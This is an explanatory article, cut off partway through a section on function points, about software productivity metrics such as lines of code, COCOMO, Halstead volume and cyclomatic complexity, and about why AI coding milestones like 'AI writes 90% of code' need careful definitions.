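# Software productivity metrics and the definition of AI coding milestones

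## What software metrics count and what an AI milestone has to state

A software metric measures some aspect of a program, or of the work that went into it, as a number. The best known is lines of code, a count of the lines in a program's source files. Managers have used such numbers since the 1960s to plan budgets, compare teams and judge programmers. An AI coding milestone is a level of AI capability or use in programming, such as AI writing 90% of a company's code, stated so that people can date when it is first reached. Many of these milestones are based on software metrics, so they have the same long-standing problems.

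Three of the ten cases below come from the history of software measurement: lines of code per programmer-month, its intended replacements, and output targets for programmers. Their records are long enough to show how each count went wrong. The other seven are about AI, ranging from the prediction that AI would write 90% of code to the wording of forecasting questions. They cover the public claims, forecasts and safety rules that are now based on similar counts.

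### How software gets made

Software work starts when someone decides what a program should do. On platforms such as GitHub, where many teams keep their code, that decision often takes the form of an issue, a written description of a task that colleagues can discuss. A programmer takes on the issue, writes code and periodically records a set of related changes, with a short description, as a commit in the project's history. The team can reverse a commit later. When the work looks finished, the programmer opens a pull request, which asks colleagues to inspect the changes, and they may want corrections. Once they are satisfied, somebody merges the changes into the main version of the code, which the team periodically packages as a numbered release. Maintenance follows and can go on for years.

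*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) treats these stages as a production chain, in which each stage uses the output of the one before it. Each stage has its own counts.

| Step | What happens | Usual counts | What the counts leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify | The team agrees on what to build | Issues, design documents | Whether the task was worth doing |
| Write | Programmers or AI tools produce code | Lines, commits | Thinking time and abandoned drafts |
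| Review | Colleagues inspect the proposed change | Pull requests, reviews | How careful the review was |
| Merge | The change enters the shared code | Merged pull requests, merged lines | Scripts that someone ran once and never submitted |
| Release | Users get a new version | Releases | How much changed, and whether anyone wanted it |
| Use and maintain | People run the program and the team repairs it | Downloads, ratings, incidents | Benefits and faults that nobody reports |

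The counts near the bottom of the table are closer to what users receive, but they arrive late and depend on so many people that it is hard to credit one programmer or one tool. People use lines and commits first because these accumulate hourly and each is recorded under someone's name. Some work does not appear in any row. *The SPACE of Developer Productivity* (Forsgren, Storey and colleagues, 2021) mentions team meetings, brainstorming, helping colleagues and advising on a system's overall design, all of which are essential and nearly impossible to count.

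### Size, effort, productivity and value

Suppose an accounting program sometimes shows last month's totals. A programmer spends two days on the bug and traces it to 200 lines of old code that store results for reuse but fail to refresh them. The lines are no longer needed, so the programmer deletes them. The totals are then correct, and the program runs faster, which saves each of its 1,000 users a minute a day.

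Size is how much software there is, and here it fell by 200 lines. Effort is the time spent on the work, here two days for one person. Value is what the change is worth to the program's users, who now get correct accounts and together save nearly 17 hours of waiting every day. Productivity is value divided by effort, and by that measure it was very high over these two days.

A manager who measures lines instead of value gets a different answer, which depends on the counting rule, the written rule for what to include. If only added lines count, the programmer produced nothing. If the manager counts the net change, the figure is minus 100 lines a day. If deletions also count as work, the figure is 100 lines a day, which looks respectable but would be the same if the programmer had added 200 useless lines.

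Wagner and Deissenboeck (2019), in *Defining Productivity in Software Engineering*, define productivity with effort as the input and value to users or customers as the output. They judge value by how well the software serves its purpose, which includes both what it does and how well it does it. They don't equate value with market price because many organisations write software only for their own use. On their account, a productive team builds what users need without wasting effort. The definition is sound but hard to apply, because value is much harder to measure than hours, which are fairly easy to record. They concede that software engineering has no universally valid way of measuring productivity.

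AI has made the gap between the amount of code and its value easier to see. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build coding agents (AI programs that do programming tasks in many steps), describes an organisation whose AI-generated code grew from about four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, a 45-fold increase in the annual rate. Someone there told the researchers that they could not convert those lines into a sum of money and did not know what the increase was worth.

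### Proxies and construct validity

Nobody can measure the value of software directly from its code, so people use a proxy, a quantity that is easy to count and stands in for one that is hard to observe. *Software Engineering Metrics* (Kaner and Bond, 2004) uses the older term "surrogate measure" and notes that a surrogate yields an unambiguous number without any theory of how that number relates to the thing of interest. Lines of code has been a surrogate for effort, functionality and complexity, according to *History of software metrics as a subject area* (1999). No single count is likely to suit all three.

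Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is named after. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies it to AI benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models on abilities such as reasoning.

Tempero and Ralph (2026), in *Making Software Metrics Useful*, explain a check from an earlier textbook, which is that measurements should put two things in the same order as a direct comparison would. They imagine someone who notices that gardens with rocks are harder to manage and so rates gardens by how few rocks they have. But rocks vary in size, some of them help the garden, and a rocky garden can be better than a bare one. Lines of code measure length well, but they fail the same check as a measure of value. Net line count ranks a 200-line feature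 that nobody uses above a bug fix that adds fewer lines. Tempero and Ralph would still keep some metrics that fail the check, provided they tend to move with the attribute, and combine several of them, but they object to the search for one best number.

The same count can be valid for one use and invalid for another. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, states the general principle that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. It takes from the psychologist Samuel Messick two ways validity can fail. A measure may leave out part of what it is meant to measure, as a commit count leaves out mentoring, or it may respond to something irrelevant, as a line count responds to the choice of programming language.

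Some organisations now treat an engineer's token spend as a sign of productivity. Tokens are the small pieces of text, often parts of words, in which AI companies meter what a model reads and writes. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) compared token spend with commits for 404 engineers over five weeks at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, spend at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times spend at the 10th. When an engineer's own spend doubled, commits rose by only about 10%. Part of the reason is that employees also use agents for work other than writing code. In a company survey, technical employees reported such use that week in 89% of their evaluations of an agent.

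These figures do not show that the extra tokens were wasted, because commits are also only a proxy and miss analysis, design and review. But tokens are an input. Token counts measure how heavily an engineer uses agents, and a manager who treats them as output can misjudge how much the engineer has produced.

### Noise, bias and changes of meaning

A noisy measure scatters around the right value. Git, which most teams use to keep the history of their code, has more than one method of comparing two versions of a file to find the changed lines. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites earlier research in which switching methods altered the count of changed lines in 1.7% to 8.2% of commits. If switching raises some counts and lowers others, the differences mostly cancel out over thousands of commits.

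A biased measure errs in one direction, and collecting more data makes the result more precise without removing the bias. A program in assembly language, which spells out individual machine instructions, needs far more lines than the same program in a modern language, so counting lines makes the assembly programmer look more productive. Lines of code per programmer-month also divides the output of coding alone by the time spent on all development work. Sommerville (2008) explains in *Software productivity* that the months include requirements, design, testing and documentation. A constant bias can still be harmless in comparisons over time. If a count is always 30% too high, for example, the code has still doubled when the count doubles.

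That comparison fails when the meaning of the measure changes, as it has with commits. *The Ground Is Shifting* (Bock, Mockus and Vasilescu, 2026) describes squash-merging, which collapses all the commits in a pull request into one when it is merged. Three weeks of work in twenty commits then appears as a single commit by one author on one date. Adoption rose from 18% of projects in 2016 to 39% in 2025, counting any project with at least one recognisable squash-merge. In Transformers, a popular library of AI code, a merged pull request contains 7.3 commits on average. If a similar project switched from keeping every commit to squashing them all, its commit count would fall to about a seventh of what it was for the same amount of work.

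AI agents make commit counts overstate human effort. Researchers have long used these counts to estimate that effort, assuming that a person spent time on each commit. An agent can now produce a commit, with a plausible message and timestamp, that took a person almost no time.

Manufacturers face a related problem called drift, which Minitab's *What is measurement stability?* defines as a change in bias over time. Their engineers detect it by measuring the same master part repeatedly, because a change in the reading shows that something in the measuring process has changed. Software has no equivalent of the master part, since nobody can measure a standard month of programming with both the 2016 and the 2026 counts. A coding milestone always compares one date with another, so a change in what a metric means threatens it more than noise or a steady bias does.

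### What a milestone is for, and where it can fail

Forecasters want an event they can date and later check. Companies want a figure to publish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for instance, reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of merged code in May 2026. Safety policies need a milestone at which some obligation begins. According to Kaner and Bond, validation matters more as the stakes rise, so a rough count that helps a team track its own habits may be useless for deciding when a company must add safeguards.

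Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, recommend that governments set observable triggers for rethinking their plans. Their examples include AI completing multiweek software projects on its own and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Both are sensible things to watch for, but they need more precise definitions before governments can use them. A project that takes a newcomer several weeks may take an expert three days, and 50% of research could mean half the hours, half the experiments or half the budget.

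A milestone for AI code share has to state which body of code it covers, what counts as a line, and the level, period and source of the figures. It also needs a rule for whether a line counts as AI's in cases such as a programmer accepting a suggestion and then rewriting half of it. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimates AI's share both of merged code and of all useful code, including scripts that run once, and the two estimates differ by tens of percentage points.

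The definition of a milestone can change forecasts by decades. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some of that gap reflects the time employers would need to adopt the machines, but different framings of the same definition can also shift answers by ten to fifteen years. Even an exactly worded definition may leave a loophole. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for forecasters, lists "trivial pathways" as one way a question can fail. A company could reach a 90% share of AI-written code by having an agent generate huge files of test data.

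After a milestone is specified, someone has to resolve it by judging whether its conditions were met. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling a cultured-meat dish for under $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear how the bet should resolve, because its specification left an arbiter to work out what "regularly" selling something meant and what counted as a restaurant. Even a well-specified milestone may be impossible to resolve if the judge cannot get the evidence, and the records behind an AI code share usually belong to the company making the claim.

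The judge may also find that the wording conflicts with the evident intent. *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a suggestion that clear wording should override intent. A commenter objected that people disagree about what is clear, and cited a question that its author had thought unambiguous but another forecaster had not.

Interpretation is what people conclude from the result. Metaculus, a forecasting site, tries to limit misreadings in advance. Under its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, writers should match the title to the resolution conditions, and its *Question Approval Checklist* includes a check on whether the headline claims more or less than the criteria do. Even so, according to a commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, it is not uncommon for a Metaculus question to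 resolve against the fairly clear common-sense answer because of a technicality.

A correct resolution can also mislead. Suppose an impartial judge confirms that AI wrote 90% of the lines that one company merged in a certain month. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* sets out the inferences that validity theorists would examine next, from the score to similar tasks, then to performance in the real domain, then to a decision. Here, they would ask whether other code at other companies would give the same figure, whether the share of lines is any guide to the share of the work, and whether anyone should hire, invest or regulate differently because of it. AI may have written the easy lines while programmers spent the month on specification and review. The percentage would also omit the work of a programmer who spent the month on fixes like the 200-line deletion.

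## Lines of code per programmer-month

Lines of code per programmer-month is the number of source lines a project delivers, divided by the total months of work people put into it. A project that delivers 12,000 lines after four people have worked on it for six months averages 500 lines per programmer-month. *A Study of Quantitative Measurements of Programmer Productivity* (Spooner, 1982), a master's thesis written for a US Navy software office, called it the most common productivity measure in the industry and "not very good". By then, critics had been calling it a poor measure for several years.

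### How the count became standard

The line was an obvious unit when programmers typed their programs on punched cards. *Software productivity* explains that each card held one statement, so a program's length was the number of cards in the deck. *History of software metrics as a subject area* reports that by the late 1960s managers routinely measured productivity in lines per programmer-month and quality in defects per thousand lines. Spooner writes that many people had for years regarded programming as an art, and people don't expect to measure progress in art. The term "software engineering" also appeared in the late 1960s, and engineers are expected to measure their work.

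*Understanding Software Productivity* (Scacchi, 1995) reviews a dozen of the main large studies that came later, starting with Walston and Felix's classic study of lines per person-hour at IBM. Vosburg and colleagues gathered records of 44 projects in nine countries at ITT, a telecommunications company. The projects totaled more than 2.3 million statements and 1,500 person-years of work, or roughly 130 statements per person-month.

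Companies used line counts to estimate costs, to compare languages and tools, and to judge people. When Spooner interviewed staff at four firms in 1982, System Development Corporation was basing its cost estimates on lines of code and pages of documentation. IBM's Santa Teresa laboratory counted lines per person-year, mainly to see whether new tools helped and whether its programmers stayed within what it believed was the industry range of 800 to 2,500 lines a year. Amdahl, which made IBM-compatible computers, counted lines for its applications programmers but gave the count little weight. Managers there judged programmers by whether they finished tasks on an agreed schedule.

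Judging programmers was the most doubtful use of the metric, partly because nobody agreed on how much they differed. IBM's laboratory had concluded, from lines per person-year, that all programmers were equally productive in the same environment. Scacchi notes that studies of small programming tasks often find more than tenfold variation, although some of it comes from differences between the programs. According to *MacPaint and QuickDraw Source Code* (Shustek, 2010), Steve Jobs of Apple told a reporter that the graphics library QuickDraw had taken 24 man-years. Bill Atkinson had written it, on and off, in four years, and Jobs counted each of Atkinson's years as six ordinary ones.

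### What counts as a line

Nearly everyone in the industry used lines of code, Spooner found, but few agreed on what a line was. A one-line loop from Coding Horror's *Diseconomies of Scale and Lines of Code* shows why. It is in the language C and prints "hello" a hundred times. Here it is with a comment added:

```c
/* Print a greeting 100 times. */
for (i=0; i<100; ++i) printf("hello");
```

Many programmers would lay out the same loop like this:

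```c
/* Print a greeting 100 times. */
for (i=0; i<100; ++i)
{
    printf("hello");
}
```

The computer does exactly the same thing in both cases. The count depends on the rule:

| Counting rule | First layout | Second layout |
|---|---|---|
| Physical lines, with comments | 2 | 5 |
| Physical lines, without comments | 1 | 4 |
| Physical lines, without comments or lines that hold only a brace | 1 | 2 |
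| Logical statements (the loop and the print command) | 2 | 2 |
| Semicolons | 3 | 3 |
| Statements after a code generator writes the loop out in full | 100 | 100 |

A count of physical lines changes with the layout of the file, while a count of logical lines, which are statements, does not. But a logical count needs a rule for what a statement is. Some companies counted punctuation marks, such as semicolons in Pascal. By that rule, a C "for" loop containing one print statement counts as three, because two more semicolons separate the parts of the loop's first line. Generated code makes the largest difference. If a tool replaces a loop that prints a hundred times with a hundred separate print statements, and the rule includes generated code, the count is a hundred even though the program does the same thing.

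Line counts for real programs differ less than in this toy example, but still by a lot. Spooner cites a 1978 paper by Capers Jones, then at IBM, for counts of the same program that differed by more than a factor of two. Barry Boehm, who ran software research at the defence contractor TRW, reported that a pretty-printer, a tool that tidies a program's layout, could often triple the number of lines in a compact Ada program. Scacchi's review also covers a study by Bhansali and colleagues in which programmers were two to four times as productive in Ada as in Fortran or languages like Pascal. Bhansali and colleagues did not specify whether they counted the code before or after tools processed it, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain was real.

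The problem persisted after punched cards fell out of use. In *The Wonderful Wizard of LoC*, Alpernas, Feldman and Peleg (2020) examined how computer scientists report the size of the software in their research papers. They concluded that no two papers' counts are comparable, because each team counts in its own way, and that in extreme cases the results can differ by a factor of ten.

The most thorough attempt to settle the rules for counting lines of code came from the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre funded by the US Department of Defense. Its report *Software Size Measurement* (Park, 1992) provides a checklist for recording what an organisation includes in its count. The checklist covers nine attributes of a statement, including its type, its origin, whether it ships with the product and whether it ever runs. Another attribute is how the code was produced, with separate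 entries for code written by people, code written by a generator and code that was removed. A company reporting how much of its code AI wrote has to make much the same distinctions. The report treats physical lines and logical statements as different measures, recommends starting with physical lines, and advises organisations to report doubtful elements separately.

The programmer-month also has to be defined. Walston and Felix divided by the time spent on the whole project. Lawrence, who studied 278 business programs in Australia, counted only the programmer's time from receiving the specification to the end of testing, which raises the score. Spooner gives 160 to 175 hours as the usual length of a month, but TRW used 152.

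A company that applies these rules consistently can compare its own projects over time, but it still can't safely compare itself with another company. The rules also can't control how wordy people's code is. According to The Shape of Code's *Average lines added/deleted by commits across languages*, different developers' versions of the same program vary a lot in length, even in the same language.

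### The language paradox

Suppose everyone agrees on how to count lines, and a team has to choose between two languages for the same program. The program needs 10,000 lines in assembly language, or 2,500 in a high-level language, where one line can do the work of several instructions. The programmers write 1,000 lines a month in either language. Requirements, design, documentation and other work take 10 months either way.

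| | Assembly language | High-level language |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Coding | 10 months | 2.5 months |
| Other work | 10 months | 10 months |
| Total | 20 months | 12.5 months |
| Lines per programmer-month | 500 | 200 |

The high-level version takes 12.5 months of work instead of 20 and gives users the same program, but its score is 60% lower. A manager who trusted the score would choose assembly language and pay for the extra 7.5 months.

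The arithmetic is easier to see as a formula. If a program has L lines, programmers write c lines a month and the other work takes F months, then

lines per programmer-month = L / (L/c + F)

A better language reduces L. Coding time, L/c, falls in proportion, but the fixed work, F, stays the same and is spread over fewer lines. If F were zero, both versions would score 1,000. This would remove the penalty for using the better language, but the measure would still not show that one team had finished the same program in a quarter of the time.

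Jones was among the first to describe this paradox, in the 1970s. In his 1977 example, which Spooner reproduces, an assembly program of 2,000 lines takes 16 weeks and a high-level version of 500 lines takes 12. Design takes four weeks in both cases, but coding and testing each take four weeks in assembly and two in the high-level language. The assembly version scores 500 lines a month and the high-level version 167. Assembly still scores higher when only coding time is counted, at 2,000 lines a month against 1,000, because each high-level line takes longer to write.

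Decades later, Jones (2012), in *Software Quality Metrics*, gave figures for a telephone switching system in ten languages. The assembly version took 782 months of work, at 480 lines a month. The version in Smalltalk, a much higher-level language, took 195 months, at 162 lines a month. Across all ten languages, the more work a version took, the more lines per month it showed. Jones reports that developers at the telecommunications company wanted to adopt newer, higher-level languages, but managers resisted because their own line counts made the old ones look more productive.

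Jones's exact figures may be unreliable. Scacchi complained that an earlier book by Jones relied on rounded numbers from unnamed sources, and noted that Jones's company sold an estimation model. But the reversal doesn't depend on Jones's data, since it follows from the arithmetic whenever a project has enough fixed work. *Cross-language productivity comparisons* (Sommerville, 2008) gives another example, in which 5,000 lines of assembly code take 28 weeks and 1,500 lines of C take 20. The assembly programmer again scores more than twice as high, with 714 lines a month against 300 for the C programmer.

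Dividing defects by lines produces a similar distortion. In one of Jones's examples, a C program has 2,000 lines and 65 defects, while a version in Java, a higher-level language, has 1,000 lines and 50 defects. These totals include mistakes in requirements, design and documents, which don't shrink with the code. The C program has 32.5 defects per thousand lines and the Java program has 50, so the C program looks better even though it has 15 more defects.

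One remedy is to convert every count into a common language. Cusumano and Kemerer did this when they compared 24 American software projects with 16 Japanese ones, restating each program's size in equivalent lines of Fortran. The Japanese projects appeared more productive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Conversion makes comparisons across languages less misleading, provided the conversion rates are right, but it doesn't correct for needlessly long programs when comparing code in the same language.

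That case matters for AI tools, which may write longer code than people do. Suppose a tool turns the 10,000-line assembly program into 20,000 lines that do the same job, and the project still takes 20 months. The score doubles from 500 to 1,000, although users gain nothing and there is twice as much code to maintain.

### Deletion, reuse and maintenance

The best-known story about line counts comes from Andy Hertzfeld, a member of Apple's original Macintosh team. He tells it in a collection of reminiscences, and MacTrast's *Amazing Apple Anecdote* (2012) reprints the opening. In early 1982 the team building the Lisa computer was trying to finish its software within six months. Some managers decided to track progress by having each engineer submit a form every Friday with the number of lines of code written that week.

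Atkinson, who had written QuickDraw and designed most of the Lisa's user interface, thought this was silly. According to Shustek's condensed version of Hertzfeld's account, Atkinson had just rewritten the part of QuickDraw that calculates regions of the screen, making it six times faster and 2,000 lines shorter, so he entered -2000 as his total for the week. Some weeks later, the managers no longer required a form from him. For scale, the Macintosh version of QuickDraw that Apple later released to the public has 17,101 lines.

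The evidence is modest and comes from a colleague's recollection. In Shustek's version, the managers only excused Atkinson from the scheme, although people sometimes tell the story as if his one number had ended it. The figure was a net change, so a count of added lines alone would probably have been positive for the same week.

Edsger Dijkstra (1988) argued in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* that people misunderstand computers because they compare them with familiar machines. Thinking of programs as manufactured goods makes it seem natural to measure programmers by how many lines they produce a month. Dijkstra mentioned in passing that this was a costly mistake because it encourages "insipid code". His main point was that anyone who insists on counting lines should treat them as "lines spent" to get the program to do its job.

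Dijkstra offered no data for this remark, which takes up one paragraph of a long talk about education. According to *Teaching Computing Science*, an introduction in *Communications of the ACM*, the talk provoked so much discussion that the editors invited colleagues to debate it in print. The controversy was about what computer science students should learn.

If writing fewer lines is better, reusing old code should count in a programmer's favour, because it provides functions without anybody having to write them again. How much credit it gets in a line count depends on the counting rule. Spooner reports that on major projects at Raytheon, a defence company, reused modules made up 40% to 60% of the lines, and that its programmers developed some new applications forty times faster than by traditional methods. Suppose a project delivered 10,000 lines and 60% of them were reused. A rule that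 counts only original code, as Amdahl's did, credits the programmers with 4,000 lines. A rule that gives reused lines 20% of the credit, as some researchers did, credits them with 5,200. A rule that gives reused lines full credit brings the total to 10,000, but it also rewards programmers for copying in old code that the program doesn't need.

Staff at Amdahl admitted that reused code deserved some credit. They were able to encourage reuse through other rewards because they gave the line count little weight. Spooner concluded that a company that takes line counts seriously will tend to be stuck writing everything from scratch.

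Maintenance is a bigger omission because it takes most of the money. According to Scacchi, maintaining a large system over its life costs two to ten times as much as developing it. A programmer who spends three days finding a fault and then corrects one line is credited with zero to two lines, depending on the counting rule. Spooner disliked line counts but thought they were the only measure available for maintenance that consists of changing individual lines.

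TRW did not measure maintenance productivity in 1982. Boehm instead recommended forecasting maintenance effort by multiplying the effort of developing the program by the fraction of its instructions that change in a typical year. If a program took 100 programmer-months to develop and 15% of it changes each year, maintenance should take about 15 programmer-months a year. Managers can use the formula to budget for maintenance, but it doesn't measure the quality of the changes.

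### Why size predicts cost

Line counts remained in use despite these objections because they are useful for estimating. Steve McConnell, a writer on software management quoted on Coding Horror, calls a project's size easily the most important influence on its effort, cost and schedule. He thinks that lines of code are a terrible way to measure size, but that the alternatives are worse.

The best-known formula is Boehm's COCOMO, short for Constructive Cost Model, which Boehm published in 1981. It grew out of a program that TRW used to prepare competitive bids for large government contracts. In its simplest form it is

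effort = a × (thousands of lines)^b

where effort is in person-months, and a and b depend on the kind of project. For a small team doing familiar work, a is 2.4 and b is 1.05. For software that has to fit tight constraints, such as the control system of an aircraft, a is 3.6 and b is 1.20. A familiar program of 10,000 lines should then take 2.4 × 10^1.05, or about 27 person-months.

| Project | Lines | Effort in person-months | Lines per person-month |
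|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar work | 10,000 | 27 | 371 |
| Familiar work | 100,000 | 302 | 331 |
| Tight constraints | 10,000 | 57 | 175 |
| Tight constraints | 100,000 | 904 | 111 |

Because b is greater than 1, effort grows faster than size. Ten times as many lines take about 11 times the effort on familiar work and 16 times under tight constraints. A larger system has more parts that must work together and more people who have to coordinate. Fuller versions of COCOMO also adjust for other factors, and Boehm found that the team's capability and the product's complexity had the strongest effects.

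McConnell's industry averages show the same pattern but are roughly half the COCOMO figures for familiar work, at 13.5 staff-months for 10,000 lines and 170 for 100,000. Individual projects vary widely around such averages. In the table that Coding Horror reproduces, projects of 10,000 lines produce anywhere from 2,000 to 25,000 lines a year. When Mohanty put data from one large project into 20 estimation models, the cost estimates varied by about a factor of ten. Scacchi suggests that each model might still be accurate in the organisation that created it, since it reflects how that organisation counts its costs. So a line count predicts effort best where a company has calibrated the formula on its own past projects. The estimator also has to guess the number of lines before anyone writes the code.

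Code size also seems to predict maintenance effort. Entropic Thoughts' *Lines of code are useful* lists line counts for 19 open-source projects, along with their numbers of active maintainers (people with more than five commits in six months). Blender, a 3D graphics program, has 2.8 million lines and 71 maintainers, and the web server nginx has 250,000 lines and 4. The article suggests, as a rough guide, one more maintainer for every 25,000 lines, but the ratio varies widely between projects, from about 8,000 lines per maintainer to more than 60,000. The comparison also can't separate cause from effect, because a popular project attracts contributors, who then write more code.

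Lines of code can predict cost if they rise and fall with it, but they don't measure output, because they include whatever adds cost without adding value. Spooner remarks that a construction engineer would not describe a building by its number of bricks. A brick count would still be a decent guide to the building's cost, because bricks cost money and take time to lay. But if two builders put up equally good houses and one uses twice as many bricks, that builder has used more material to produce the same amount of housing.

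COCOMO's formula for familiar work predicts 27 person-months for the 10,000-line program and 6 for the 2,500-line program in the other language. This exaggerates the saving, because ten months of other work in the example don't shrink with the code, but the formula correctly predicts less effort for the shorter program. Lines per programmer-month uses the same two counts but rates the longer program higher, because it treats lines as the product. Dijkstra's complaint that lines are booked on the wrong side of the ledger applies to this metric but largely not to COCOMO, which treats lines as a source of effort.

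Dividing lines by effort also doesn't reveal why one team scores differently from another. If effort depended only on size, as in the simplest COCOMO formula, the result would be almost the same for every project of a given kind, such as 371 lines a month at 10,000 lines and 331 at 100,000. Teams would differ only where they departed from the formula. A team might depart from it because it is skilled, writes wordy code, has an easy task or uses a different counting rule.

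Boehm knew most of these problems, but after reviewing other measures of source code, he still concluded that none was fundamentally more informative than lines per unit of time. Scacchi drew a narrower conclusion from the same evidence, that line counts should be treated as ordinal. They might help rank teams, but a team with twice the score is not necessarily twice as productive. The language paradox suggests that even the ranking is unreliable unless the teams use the same language for similar work.

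Entropic Thoughts defends a limited use of lines of code as a measure of output. It uses Fred Brooks's distinction between the complexity a problem requires and the complexity programmers add by accident. Both raise costs, but only the first makes software more useful. If a programmer's code contains the two in a steady proportion, a month with twice as many lines has probably added about twice as much value. The proportion is likely to change once managers reward lines. It could also change when a programmer starts using an AI agent, because the agent may need more or fewer lines than the programmer for the same job.

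## Halstead measures, cyclomatic complexity and function points

*History of software metrics as a subject area* recounts that by the mid-1970s programmers used so many different languages that the faults of line counts were hard to ignore. Researchers began looking for better measures. Maurice Halstead of Purdue University counted the symbols in a program, and Thomas McCabe counted its branches. Allan Albrecht of IBM counted what users could put into a program and get out of it, regardless of its code.

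### Counting symbols and branches

This function in C works out the charge on an overdue invoice, at 5 for each day after the thirtieth, up to a maximum of 100:

```c
int late_fee(int days)
{
    int fee = 0;
    if (days > 30)
        fee = 5 * (days - 30);
    if (fee > 100)
        fee = 100;
    return fee;
}
```

Halstead divided a program's symbols into operators, which do something, and operands, which they do it to. Leaving out the header, type names and punctuation, this function has 10 operators (three equals signs, two ifs, two greater-than signs, a multiplication, a subtraction and a return). It has 13 operands, which are the variables and numbers. The length, N, is therefore 23 symbols. Only six of the operators and six of the operands are different from one another, so the vocabulary, n, is 12. Halstead's volume is

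N log₂ n = 23 × log₂ 12 ≈ 82

Picking one of 12 symbols takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits, so the volume is roughly the length of the function in bits. Unlike a count of physical lines, the volume doesn't change with the layout. It still needs a rule for which symbols to count, because including the four semicolons would raise it to 100.

McCabe drew a program as a graph, in which the nodes are statements and the edges are the possible steps from one statement to the next. The cyclomatic number is

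E − N + 2P

where E is the number of edges, N is now the number of nodes, and P is the number of separate graphs, which is 1 for a single function. The function above has six nodes: set the fee to zero, test the days, work out the charge, test the fee, cap it, and return it. It has seven edges, because each test can lead to two places. Its cyclomatic number is 7 − 6 + 2 = 3.

*Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC* (Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2015) explains that cyclomatic complexity can be calculated more quickly by counting the decisions and adding one. The paper also warns that different tools give different answers because they count different things as decisions. Programmers often treat 10 or 15 as the highest acceptable complexity for one function.

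If "min" and "max" are available from a library, a programmer could write the same function like this:

```c
int late_fee(int days)
{
    return min(100, max(0, 5 * (days - 30)));
}
```

| Measure | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Physical lines | 9 | 4 |
| Halstead volume | 82 | 33 |
| Cyclomatic number | 3 | 1 |

Both versions charge every customer the same amount, but the second scores less than half as high as the first on all three measures. A manager who used any of them to measure output would conclude that the second programmer had done much less work.

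### What complexity measures add to a line count

Basili and Hutchens (1981), in *Analyzing a Syntactic Family of Complexity Metrics*, tested measures like these on 19 compilers, programs that translate code into machine instructions. University of Maryland students had written the compilers, some alone and others in teams. For each part of each compiler, the researchers compared five measures with the number of changes the students made during development, which earlier work had linked to the number of errors. The measures included a count of statements, or logical lines, the cyclomatic number, and the researchers' own hybrid, which added 10% for each level of nesting and counted badly structured code double.

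The measures were much the same. The statement count had a correlation of 0.88 with the cyclomatic number and 0.98 with the hybrid. The cyclomatic number predicted changes better than the statement count in only 4 of the 19 projects, and the hybrid did so in 10, about as many as chance would give. Basili and Hutchens, who called the statement count "the metric to beat", also found that code with more decisions per statement did not need more changes.

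Within one student's compiler, longer procedures tended to need more changes, but across whole projects by different people, even the statement count had almost no relationship to the number of changes. Among the six students who worked alone, the rate ranged from about 28 to 116 changes per 100 statements.

Later studies used far more code. Entropic Thoughts summarises one by Revilla and van der Meulen, who analysed over 70,000 small C programs written for 59 tasks. Lines of code correlated at 0.82 with Halstead volume and 0.78 with the cyclomatic number. Herraiz and Hassan studied more than 200,000 C files from the Arch Linux operating system and found that lines of code correlated at 0.91 with Halstead's measures and 0.72 with McCabe's.

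A measure that correlates highly with size could still be useful, because the part that doesn't overlap with size might predict faults. Researchers test this by controlling for size, which means comparing pieces of code as if they had the same length. It Will Never Work in Theory's *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-Oriented Metrics* (2011) describes such a test of metrics for classes, the units into which many modern languages divide a program. The metrics lost all predictive power once the researchers controlled for the number of lines. Shepperd, in *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric*, concluded that for much software McCabe's number is only a proxy for lines of code, and often a worse predictor. The Shape of Code's *Halstead/McCabe* (2025) calls both measures complicated ways of calculating lines of code, and attributes some of their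 continuing appeal to a strong brand.

Landman and colleagues disagree, at least about McCabe's cyclomatic number, which they concluded is not redundant. They reviewed 33 earlier papers and then measured 17.6 million Java methods (Java's term for functions) and 6.3 million C functions. R², the share of the variation in one count that a straight-line relationship with the other explains, was 0.40 for Java and 0.44 for C, lower than in most of the earlier papers.

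The results differ partly because many earlier researchers added up the counts for all the functions in a file before comparing them. When Landman and colleagues did the same, R² rose to 0.73 for Java and 0.70 for C. A file with more functions tends to have more lines and more branches, whatever the individual functions are like. The most extreme case in their review is a 1984 paper on 517 pieces of Fortran code, which at first found no correlation. After sorting the pieces into five groups by size and averaging each group, the paper reported an R² of 0.94 from the five points.

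So a programmer can learn something from the cyclomatic number of a single function, because one 100-line function may have no branches and another may have thirty. But Landman and colleagues tested only whether the two counts are correlated, not whether McCabe's predicts faults or effort better. Productivity measures also add up the code of a whole month or company, and at that scale the difference between the counts largely disappears. Landman and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Yu and colleagues that found a correlation of nearly 1 between the lines in a whole system and its total cyclomatic complexity. A company that replaced lines with cyclomatic complexity in its reports would probably see almost the same trend.

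### How to count function points

According to InformIT's *Function Points*, Albrecht published function points in 1979, and by 1984 IBM had added complexity levels and a set of system characteristics. The method starts from the user's view of a program. Albrecht's *Measuring Application Development and Maintenance*, a draft IBM guideline from 1983, lists five elements to count. In this method, a "file" is a group of related data, such as all the customer records, and may not match any one file on a disk.

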